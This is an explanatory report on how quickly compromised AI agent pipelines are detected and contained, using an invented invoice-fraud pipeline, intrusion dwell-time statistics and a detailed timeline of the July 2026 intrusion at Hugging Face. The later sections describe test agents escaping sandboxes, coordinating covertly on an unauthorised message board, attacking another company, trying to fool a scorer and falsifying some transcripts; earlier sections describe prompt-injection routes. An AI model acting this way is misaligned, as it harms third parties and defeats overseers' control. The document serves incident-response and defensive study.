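# How fast a compromised AI agent pipeline must be detected, and how it can be contained

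## What a compromised agent pipeline is and how detection delay is measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next and then does it, for instance by sending an email, querying a database or running code. An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which one or more AI agents read inputs, pass results on and act through tools. Such systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

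A compromise begins when an agent starts acting outside its authorised purpose. The harm depends on how soon someone notices, how soon someone stops the pipeline, and how much of the agents' work people can still undo. Security teams have long measured these delays in ordinary computer networks, usually in days. An agent may act every few seconds, so the same measures need some adjustment for agent pipelines.

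### An invoice pipeline

A company might use four agents to process its supplier invoices. The reader agent opens incoming emails and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The checker compares these with the purchase order. The bookkeeper enters the invoice in the ledger and maintains the supplier file, which holds each supplier's bank details. The payer sends the payment instruction to the bank.

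The company is invented, but this kind of fraud is common. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million scam emails that impersonated the target companies' chief executives and attached a fake invoice to try to get accounts-payable staff to pay nearly $50,000. Those emails targeted people, but in October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security reported an invoice fraud campaign that also targeted email agents. It used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

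Each agent in the pipeline has a language model and tools, which are functions it calls to use systems such as the mailbox, the ledger database and the bank's payment interface. It also has credentials, the secret keys or tokens that prove its identity to the bank or to another agent. It may have persistent memory, which consists of notes it keeps from one task to the next ("this supplier bills twice a month, pay both"). In a hand-off, the output of one agent becomes the input of the next. For example, the payer receives only what the other agents produced from the supplier's email, not the email itself.

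The four agents have unequal powers. The reader can change almost nothing, yet it takes in text from anyone who knows the company's email address, while the payer can move money and takes in nothing from outside. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which low-privilege agents retrieve, review agents evaluate and high-privilege agents act. It connects this pattern with the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a component with few privileges causes a more privileged one to misuse its legitimate authority. A stranger can't instruct the company's bank directly, but can cause the payer to send money to the wrong account by getting a false account number past the reader and the checker.

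### Four routes to compromise

Prompt injection arrives through hostile input. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant.

A stolen credential lets an outsider act under the agent's identity without influencing the model. Someone who copies the payer's key can use another computer to order payments, and the bank will attribute them to the payer. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that such thefts happen when organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

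A tampered component is a tool, software library or extension that someone altered before the agent used it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists an incident in which someone used a compromised build credential to put a destructive instruction into an official release of the extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. A credential compromised at a software maker can therefore leave its customers with a tampered component.

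The last route is the agent's own learned behaviour, which requires no attacker. The directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a reboot.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts threats in a similar way by their source, into flaws inside the agent, attacks by outsiders, and failures that arise when agents interact with tools and with one another. The route of compromise determines when detection delay begins. With hostile input, the starting point is fairly clear because it is the step at which the agent follows the planted instruction. With a stolen key, the delay begins at the first unauthorised use, which may come weeks after the theft. With learned behaviour, investigators must judge when it begins, since no outside event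 marks the moment a permitted shortcut became a forbidden one.

Persistent memory also makes it harder to tell when a compromise began. Arthur's *How to Detect Malicious or Compromised AI Agents* (2026), a software vendor's guide, points out that content planted in an agent's memory can change its later behaviour without a direct call linking the two. If the reader follows a hidden instruction on Monday to save a false note about a supplier, and the payer acts on that note on Thursday, the compromise dates from Monday, but an investigator who looks only at Thursday's run will date it three days too late.

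### Hijacked agents, overreaching agents and attackers with agents

Reports on "agent incidents" often mix three cases that carry different evidence.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes over someone else's agent, as the senders of the emails in Mascellino's report hoped to do.

Overreach happens when an agent exceeds its task with no outsider involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was far larger. It was an outside attack for Hugging Face but overreach for OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. OpenAI described the agents' actions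 as an unintended by-product of attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorized.

Attackers also use agents as tools. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single operator who used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, break into 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. The agents did what their operator wanted, and no victim's agent pipeline was compromised, so the case indicates only how quickly one person can now attack many targets, and therefore how quickly defenders may have to respond. It does not show where in a pipeline a compromise would become visible, or what the pipeline's owner could undo afterwards.

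### The timeline

An incident has seven points: the compromise, the first harmful action, the first recorded signal, the alert, the human decision, containment and recovery.

The first recorded signal is the earliest log entry from which a reviewer could have told that something was wrong, though often nobody reads it at the time. The alert comes when a monitor notifies someone of the problem. A monitor is a program, model or person that watches a pipeline and raises alerts but does not itself block steps. Containment means stopping the compromised agent from acting further or spreading. Recovery means repairing the damage, and it can take much longer.

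Suppose the invoice pipeline takes one step every twelve seconds, needs ten steps per invoice and works through its queue without pausing. At nine in the morning, the reader agent opens an email with hidden instructions to report that a regular supplier has changed banks and that a colleague has already confirmed the change. The times in this example are invented.

| Point | Clock time | Steps since compromise | What happens |
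| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compromise | 09:00 | 0 | The reader follows the hidden instruction and passes on a false account number |
| First harmful action | 09:01 | 5 | The bookkeeper overwrites the supplier's real account |
| First recorded signal | 09:02 | 10 | The payment log shows money going to an account that entered the file a minute earlier |
| Alert | 09:30 | 150 | A monitor that compares the logs every half hour notifies the accounts desk |
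| Human decision | 10:10 | 350 | A clerk, having phoned the supplier, decides to stop the pipeline |
| Containment | 10:15 | 375 | An administrator halts all four agents and revokes the payer's key |
| Recovery | 16:00 next day | none | Staff finish restoring the supplier file, the ledger and the agents' memory, and recover what money they can |

Dwell time is the time from the start of a compromise to its detection. Here it is thirty minutes, from 09:00 to the alert at 09:30. Reaction time is the time from the first alert to effective containment, here forty-five minutes. Together they total seventy-five minutes, during which the pipeline could act on the false account.

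The supplier had four invoices in the queue that morning, and the payer settled them at 09:02, 09:14, 09:40 and 10:04. A better monitor that raised the alert at 09:02 would have cut dwell time from thirty minutes to two. With the same forty-five-minute reaction time, the pipeline would have stopped at 09:47, after three of the four payments had gone out. An automatic stop at the original alert would have prevented the last two payments. Preventing the first payment as well would have required either an alert and a stop within ten steps of the compromise, or a pre-action check, a control that must approve an action before it runs.

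Dwell time depends on what counts as detection. The monitor flagged the payment at 09:30, but nobody at the company understood what had happened until 10:10. If detection means the clerk's understanding, dwell time is seventy minutes, and adding the forty-five minutes of reaction counts the period from 09:30 to 10:10 twice. Ending dwell time at the alert avoids this, but it also lets a company report a short dwell time when nobody opens the alerts its monitors send.

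Real incidents do not always follow the order in the table. A mail filter may log a suspicious message before any agent reads it, so the signal comes before the compromise. There may also be no useful signal. The six-agency guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits that access and approves payments. Because these actions run under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The equivalent in the invoice example would be the company learning of the fraud three weeks later, when the supplier calls to ask about the missing money.

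### Counting in steps as well as minutes

Security teams usually measure detection delay in ordinary networks by median dwell time, which Reed (2023) defines as how many days the median intruder spends inside a victim's systems before anyone detects them. Yearly surveys such as Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* are the standard source for this figure. The dwell time in the invoice case is zero when counted in whole days.

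Minutes are better, but they are still a poor guide to how much a compromised agent has done. Harm accumulates through actions, and the number of steps tracks those more closely than elapsed time does. On hardware that takes a step every two seconds, the same thirty minutes would cover 900 steps instead of 150. If the compromise happened at six on a Friday evening with an empty queue, sixty hours might pass without another action.

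*StepShield* (2026), a study of when detectors flag misbehaving agents, measures delay from the first rogue step in a run, *s_r*, to the step at which the detector first flags the run, *s_d*. The "intervention gap" is the average of *s_d* − *s_r* over the rogue runs that the detector flags. A positive gap means late detection, while a negative one means that the detector flagged the run before anything had gone wrong, presumably because of some harmless pattern.

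The average can mislead because an alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to zero, a perfect score, and because it excludes runs the detector missed. *StepShield* therefore also reports the share of detected runs flagged within a set number of steps, and multiplies it by the share of rogue runs detected. A detector that catches half of all rogue runs, 80% of them in time, gives useful warning in 40% of rogue runs.

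Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured in steps whether a warning leaves time to act. They logged 2,082 runs of a multi-agent system, averaging 14 steps each, and recorded the step at which planted material entered a run. In the attacks that succeeded, their detector raised its alarm a median of twelve steps before the end of the run, and the harm in this set-up came only after the run ended. At the invoice pipeline's pace, twelve steps take two minutes and 24 seconds, which is plenty of time for an automatic stop but too little for a clerk who has to phone a supplier.

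Steps also matter because each hand-off can change what there is to detect. A false account number is easiest to catch next to the email it came from. By the time it reaches the payer, it looks like an ordinary entry in the supplier file. Xu and colleagues write that multi-step tool use can amplify small compromises into failures of the whole run, and *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that planted errors became harder to detect as they moved down a four-stage pipeline. A one-minute delay that spans three hand-offs may therefore be worse for the defender than an hour in which the reader sits idle.

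Measuring delay in steps also has faults. Opening an email and sending $50,000 each count as one step. Ten readers working in parallel take ten steps in the time that one reader takes one, so a figure in steps means little unless we know which agents it covers. A thief who uses the payer's key from another computer adds no steps to the pipeline's log. People and banks also work in clock time, and the clerk needed forty minutes however fast the agents ran. The six agencies warn that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring, and measuring by how much requires both steps and clock time. In the invoice case, the pipeline took 200 steps, or processed twenty invoices, in the forty minutes between the alert and the clerk's decision. Whether that is too slow depends on how soon the pipeline reaches an action that nobody can undo or compensate for. If the bank cannot recall the first payment,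 the pipeline reached that point at step ten.

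## What dwell-time statistics and incident-response practice show

The invoice company might not hear of the fraud from its supplier for three weeks, which would be a fairly normal delay for a break-in to an ordinary computer network. In 2025, when an organisation learned of a break-in from an outside party, the intruder had typically been in the network for 25 days, according to Google Cloud, whose Mandiant business investigates break-ins for customers.

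### Dwell time since 2011

In 2011, the median intrusion went undetected for 416 days. That figure fell to 205 days in 2014, 99 in 2016, 56 in 2019, 24 in 2020 and a low of 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The share of intrusions discovered within a week rose from 15% in 2018 to 41.5% in 2025.

The 2025 figures vary with who noticed the intruder first.

| Who noticed first | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
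| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation itself | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outside party, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 11 days | 25 days |
| The attacker, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

Organisations found a larger share of intrusions themselves than in 2024, when they found 43%, and they found them a day sooner. The increase in dwell time came from intrusions that outsiders or the attackers revealed.

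The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the increase largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Google Cloud instead suggested, when it announced the figures, that attackers had become better at evading defences. Both explanations may be true, but the change in the mix of cases fits the data better. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups investigators encountered, up from 8% a year earlier. The share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, which would be odd if intruders in general had become better at hiding.

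### How the median can mislead

Investigators calculate the median by measuring each case from the first evidence of the attacker, sorting the cases by length and taking the middle one. The median can rise even when every kind of intrusion gets shorter. In the following invented sample, a firm investigates nine intrusions in one year and thirteen in the next.

| | Dwell times of criminals (days) | Dwell times of spies (days) | Median of all cases |
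| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year one | 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 20 | 130, 150 | 11 |
| Year two | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 14 | 90, 100, 110, 120, 125, 135 | 14 |

Median dwell time fell from eight days to five for criminals and from 140 days to 115 for spies. The overall median still rose from 11 days to 14 because the firm saw six spies instead of two.

Intrusions that nobody has detected are missing from the sample. If one more spy had stayed hidden for over 90 days in year two, the true median would have been 52 days, halfway between 14 and 90. The median of a larger sample would vary less, but it would still leave out undetected intrusions. About 62% of Google Cloud's 2025 cases were detected within 30 days. Nobody knows how many other intrusions went unnoticed for more than a month, but if there were 24 for every hundred that Google Cloud investigated, the median of the whole group would exceed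 30 days.

Some undetected break-ins will turn up in a later year's figures. A company that installs better monitoring and finds a two-year-old break-in raises the median dwell time for the year of discovery, so better detection can make the figures look worse.

The sample also leaves out break-ins that organisations handled on their own. Many of these were probably short, since a company that stops an intruder quickly has little reason to hire investigators. Leaving them out raises the median, whereas leaving out undetected intrusions lowers it.

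Ransomware also distorts the figure, because attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment. In 44% of the ransomware cases in 2025, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker, after a median of five days. That number reflects how long the attacker chose to wait and is little evidence of how well the victim was monitoring. A year with more ransomware can therefore have a shorter median even if no defender has improved, and the spread of ransomware probably explains part of the decline since 2011.

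Google Cloud also reports that 48.1% of ransomware intrusions came to light within a week in 2025, down from 56.5% in 2024. This decline conflicts with its statement that ransomware operators have "collapsed" their dwell times.

The start date can also be wrong. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, a backdoor that spies use to keep access to a network, lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If the earliest logs are gone, investigators can date the break-in only from the oldest surviving trace, so the recorded dwell time may be much too short.

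### How fast intruders move after entry

Dwell time does not indicate how soon an intruder does harm. Two other measures come closer.

Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. Security researchers call this a hand-off, a term unrelated to hand-offs between agents. The median time from the first group's entry to the second group's access fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

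That figure covers only the 9% of cases in which groups divided the work this way, and it measures the time until the second group gains access, which may be well before that group acts. The first group used to advertise its access for sale, but now it often installs the second group's software automatically during the initial infection.

In one 2025 case, the second group's software arrived about 70 minutes after the first infection, and its operators began exploring the network about 45 minutes later. For nearly two hours, defenders might have ended the intrusion by cleaning a single computer. The second group later stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware.

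Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they enter to another in the network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. It described the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. A few slow intrusions can raise an average, so the typical breakout in 2025 may have taken less than 29 minutes.

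Breakout time leaves out thefts in which the intruder never needs a second system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an employee's account. The account already had access to the online services that held the data, so there was no movement through the network to detect.

An intruder who breaks out to other systems after half an hour and goes unnoticed for two weeks has almost the whole two weeks to work. A median dwell time of 14 days therefore doesn't mean that defenders have 14 days to prevent harm.

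### The incident-response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides incident response into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as setting policies, listing the organisation's systems and testing its backups. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

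Suppose someone steals an employee's password. The defenders detect an unusual login, then analyse it to find out whether it is an attack and what the account has accessed. They contain the attack by disabling the account and disconnecting the affected computers. To eradicate it, they remove any software left behind and close the intruder's original way in. They then recover by restoring altered files from backup and putting the systems back into use.

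The analysis takes time because most unusual logins are harmless. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an adverse event, which may turn out to be harmless, from an incident, which endangers or is about to endanger information or systems, or breaks the law or security rules. In the invoice example, the clerk spent forty minutes on this analysis.

NIST's 2012 guide presented incident response as a cycle, in which a review after each incident improved preparation for the next. At that time, incidents were relatively rare and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new guidance recommends sharing lessons as soon as they emerge.

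Responders sometimes delay containing an intruder and keep watching until they have found every route into the network, so that they can close them all at once. An intruder who has been there for months may have several ways back in, such as spare accounts and hidden programs. If the responders disable only the account they have noticed, the intruder learns of the investigation and can switch to another account, delete evidence or start encrypting files.

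While defenders wait, the intruder can do more harm. That risk may be acceptable with a spy who has been quietly reading email for a year, but much less so with a ransomware group. In fast ransomware attacks, defenders have often disconnected their own login systems to stop the spread, even though this shut down their business.

One of Google Cloud's customers suffered two intrusions in close succession, and the outcomes suggest that a quick response can limit the damage. In the first, the attackers stole a large amount of customer data and deployed ransomware across the network. While the customer was still recovering, another group got in through an unrelated download. The security team was on high alert and removed the second group within two hours, before it could do much damage. This is a single case, and the two groups may have differed in skill.

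### Attacks on backups and recovery systems

Recovery depends on having a clean copy of the data and working tools to restore it. Ransomware groups now systematically attack both, because a victim who can't recover is more likely to pay. Their targets include backups, the systems that manage logins, and the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine.

In one case, attackers took stored passwords from a company's backup servers and used them to delete millions of backup files from cloud storage. Another victim's backups survived because they were in storage that nobody could alter. But the attackers had deleted the settings that connected the backups to its systems, so the victim needed lengthy help from the vendor before it could start restoring anything.

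Attackers also hide malware in the tools that organisations use to rebuild their computers, so that the repair reinfects the network. If they have also taken over the login system, defenders can't rely on a simple password reset and may have to build a new one. Google Cloud recommends a separate recovery environment, with its own logins, where staff can clean and check systems before reconnecting them.

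### What carries over to agent pipelines

The M-Trends medians contain little direct evidence about compromised agents. Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and attributed most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Timings from incidents that involve agents are a better guide to how much time defenders have.

A survey of agent pipelines would have the same statistical problems. Its median dwell time would leave out undetected compromises, and it would shift if, say, prompt injections became more common relative to stolen credentials. A useful survey would separate the routes of compromise and record who noticed each compromise.

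Breakout time is harder to apply to agent pipelines. An intruder in an ordinary network has to reach another machine, which may produce unusual activity that a monitor can flag. In the invoice pipeline, the false account number travels in the agents' normal output. The five-minute data theft is a closer comparison because the stolen account, like the agents, had all the access it needed. At twelve seconds a step, even a 29-minute delay would allow 145 steps, or more than fourteen invoices.

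The argument for delaying containment is weaker too, at least for prompt injection, because the attacker may have sent one email and have no other access to the pipeline. The company can stop the agents so that no more money leaves, then save their logs and memory and trace the false account number through the ledger. Staff can also rerun the saved inputs in an isolated copy, although a language model may not behave exactly the same way twice. The main drawback is that suppliers wait longer for their money.

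A stolen credential is more like an ordinary intrusion, because the attacker may hold other credentials and revoking one alerts them. Even so, a company would need a strong reason to keep watching an attacker who can order payments at any time.

During eradication, responders in an ordinary network search for malicious software and unauthorised accounts, but the cause of a compromise in an agent pipeline may be a sentence in an email or in an agent's memory. If staff restart the reader but leave the email in its queue, the reader may follow the same instruction again.

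Mandiant's advice to treat minor alerts as signs of a larger attack also applies to pipelines. A suspicious email at the reader may be the only clear warning before a payment goes out. But staff can't investigate every odd message that an agent reads. CrowdStrike's systems produce more than 14 million leads a day for its threat hunters, and the company sends its customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. CrowdStrike also reports that leads triggered by AI agents are growing much faster than those triggered by people. A company that wants to act on weak signals therefore has to automate some of the response.

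Logs need to record what each agent read, what it saved to memory and which tools it called. They need to be kept at least as long as the memory is. If a payment agent acts in June on a false note saved in January, a company with 90 days of logs can't trace the note to the email it came from.

The advice to isolate recovery systems applies to agent pipelines almost unchanged. The bookkeeper needs permission to change the supplier file, but it doesn't need access to the file's backups. If its credentials cover both, someone who steals them can replace a supplier's account number and delete the copy that staff would use to restore it.

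## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, timed from first signal to containment

OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of the July 2026 intrusion, with times to the minute. These times are enough to calculate how long each company took to notice the agents and then to stop them.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, played a smaller part. Both ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products because the test was meant to measure their full abilities.

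The agents were trying to get passing scores on a test, and no outsider had hijacked them. They were often working on tasks that may have no solution. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents could communicate because their sandboxes all downloaded software packages from the same server. They discovered that they could leave messages on it, and later that they could reach outside their sandboxes by making it fetch pages from the internet.

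Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' logs and messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. METR found that about 1,200 of them had used the main message board by 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

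OpenAI's investigation describes the agents as breaking into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, while METR's concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents on the board had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their logs and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get around.

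### The timeline

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report, which gives no hour for the alert on 27 June.

| Time | Event | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights on the package server | |
| 27 June | A monitor raises an alert, and staff advise that the run need not stop | Under 28 hours after agents gained those rights |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident, and shut the server down later that day | Almost 9 days after agents gained those rights |
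| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server comes online | 5 hours 26 minutes after the incident opened |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 46 hours 50 minutes after the rebuild |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents write the first message on a new board | 62 hours 45 minutes after the rebuild |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents read the first data from a Hugging Face production server | 3 days 4 hours after regaining internet access |
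| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours 29 minutes after the first data |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face source code | 44 hours 12 minutes after the first data |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents regain administrator rights on OpenAI's package server | 7 days 7 hours after the rebuild |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitor raises the alert that leads to discovery | 8 days 7 hours after the first data |
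| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys | 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete an administrator account that an agent created the day before | 12 hours 52 minutes after the alert |

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records do not match exactly. On 9 July, the agents took over a test application run by a customer of a third company and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI dates their first command there with administrator rights to 11:34, but Hugging Face found such commands from 04:01. Short intervals measured from one company's timestamp to the other's may therefore be wrong by several hours.

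### Missed alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had a warning around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

The alert on 27 June was for a scan of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but staff may have taken the scan for part of the exercise, since the test asks agents to attack software.

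The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. They installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server, and shared credentials and techniques through the board. They stopped only when their activity overloaded and crashed the server late on 4 July. The responders who came to repair it the next day found an account that no employee had created.

OpenAI's measured response time depends on which event counts as the start. The next table uses 00:55 on 20 July as the time of containment.

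| Start of the compromise | First alert | Dwell time | Reaction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator rights, 26 June | 27 June | Under 28 hours | 22 to 23 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | 19 July | 11 days 12 hours | 13 hours |
| First data from Hugging Face, 11 July | 19 July | 8 days 7 hours | 13 hours |

If the June and July events were a single compromise, detection was fast and the reaction was very slow. In that case, a better monitor would have changed little, because the people who received the alert decided to let the run continue. If the rebuild on 6 July ended one compromise and a second began two days later, the main failure was in detection. The agents did lose access for those two days, which supports the second reading. However, the cause appears to be the same, since the same kind of agent was attempting the same test through the same kind of server,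 and this supports the first. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it believes its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have caught the agents before they breached Hugging Face.

The delay also increased the number of agents involved. OpenAI started more groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, not knowing that there was a message board for them to find. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

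The alert on 19 July came from a monitor that had detected unusual requests about identities and access rights on the package server, where agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. It arrived just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Someone would have had to understand the alert and cut off the agents within 2 hours and 40 minutes to protect the 956 secrets, which included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In the following two hours, agents also gained full control of the machine hosting the package server and created a new administrator account.

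The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on a weekend. Three alerts are too few to prove that staffing was the problem, but agents are no less active on weekends.

OpenAI took even longer to connect the two incidents. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruders had reached any OpenAI data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. The name of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. If the two companies had compared evidence on 17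 July, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they read its secrets.

### Detection and investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion several days before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The agents' last recovered action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. If detection was also that Monday, dwell time from the first data read was at least 43 hours, and dwell and reaction time together totalled almost 58 hours.

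That is fast compared with the median dwell time of 14 days in Google Cloud's survey, but the agents did much of their work on the first day. They read their first data early on Saturday and ran their first command that afternoon. By 22:43 they had a credential with administrator rights over several clusters, the groups of servers that run Hugging Face's services.

Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions. The IT company noze lists them by day in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

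| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between its systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and removing traces |

On 11 July the agents averaged one recorded action every eleven seconds, close to the pace of the invented invoice pipeline. Most of these actions failed, but they still made the attack harder to see because defenders had to find the few successful steps among thousands of failures.

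Several of Hugging Face's security tools recorded signs of the attack while it was under way. An AI system that sorts security alerts connected these signals, and Hugging Face credits it with revealing the compromise. But the alerts did not get the severity rating they deserved, and they did not page anyone in time to stop the attack over the weekend. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had received and investigated an alert in June. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

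The defenders were only partly responsible for the decline in activity after Saturday. Many agent runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, and METR could not establish why. The agents had also found little that would help them deceive the scorer. The attack might have been much larger by Monday if the coordinators had kept running.

During the response, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the application the agents had used as a base, according to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Without these logs, Hugging Face would have had to reconstruct the attack mostly from its own records. Agents' logs need to be checked against other evidence, since METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

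Nobody could have read 17,600 actions by hand in the time available, so Hugging Face used AI agents. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services, but they refused because the analysis involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and did not send any stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

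This speed mattered for containment as well as for the later report. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in it. Revoking only those would have left the rest usable. Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need it.

### Which controls held

Flaws in the software that processes datasets gave the agents only their first foothold. Much of their progress inside Hugging Face came from ordinary mistakes in how the company had assigned access. A configuration error gave a shared service account full administrator rights over several clusters. A key for creating valid login tokens and a key to the company's private network were stored where a compromised program could read them.

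Elsewhere, the agents also stole a credential, but its narrower permissions stopped them. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single Hugging Face server. It could read information about that server, but the system denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, datasets or software packages. The agents read an internal database without altering it, and network records rule out bulk copying from it. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym.

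It is less clear that Hugging Face's controls kept its software intact. OpenAI's report describes agents modifying a private code repository and opening a draft proposal for a change, which set off an automatic process on Hugging Face's systems. The proposal closed without reaching any released product. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An intruder with the same access that wanted to do damage might have gone further.

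At OpenAI, the network limits blocked agents that tried to connect directly. On 9 July they stopped an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, but the agent then went through the package server. The repair of 6 July blocked the agents' first three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, and their attempts on 9 July to regain administrator rights. They needed a different weakness to regain those rights on 13 July, a week after the repair. The repair did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents could reach the internet without administrator rights. OpenAI's products also use a second model to review risky tool calls, but the test ran without this safeguard.

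### Why the first clean-up failed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's responders did most of what a conventional plan would require. They took the server offline, saved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, removed the login shared by all the sandboxes, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. According to Willison, they also deleted the agents' messages.

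Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet by 00:06 on 8 July. That was 47 hours after the rebuild, but the cyber tests were not running for much of that time, so the repair withstood testing for about a day at most.

The agents had stored their earlier messages in files on the server, but now they put new ones in folder names. METR found that this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so OpenAI could not remove those permissions without preventing the server's ordinary use. The responders had closed particular routes through the server, but the agents still shared it.

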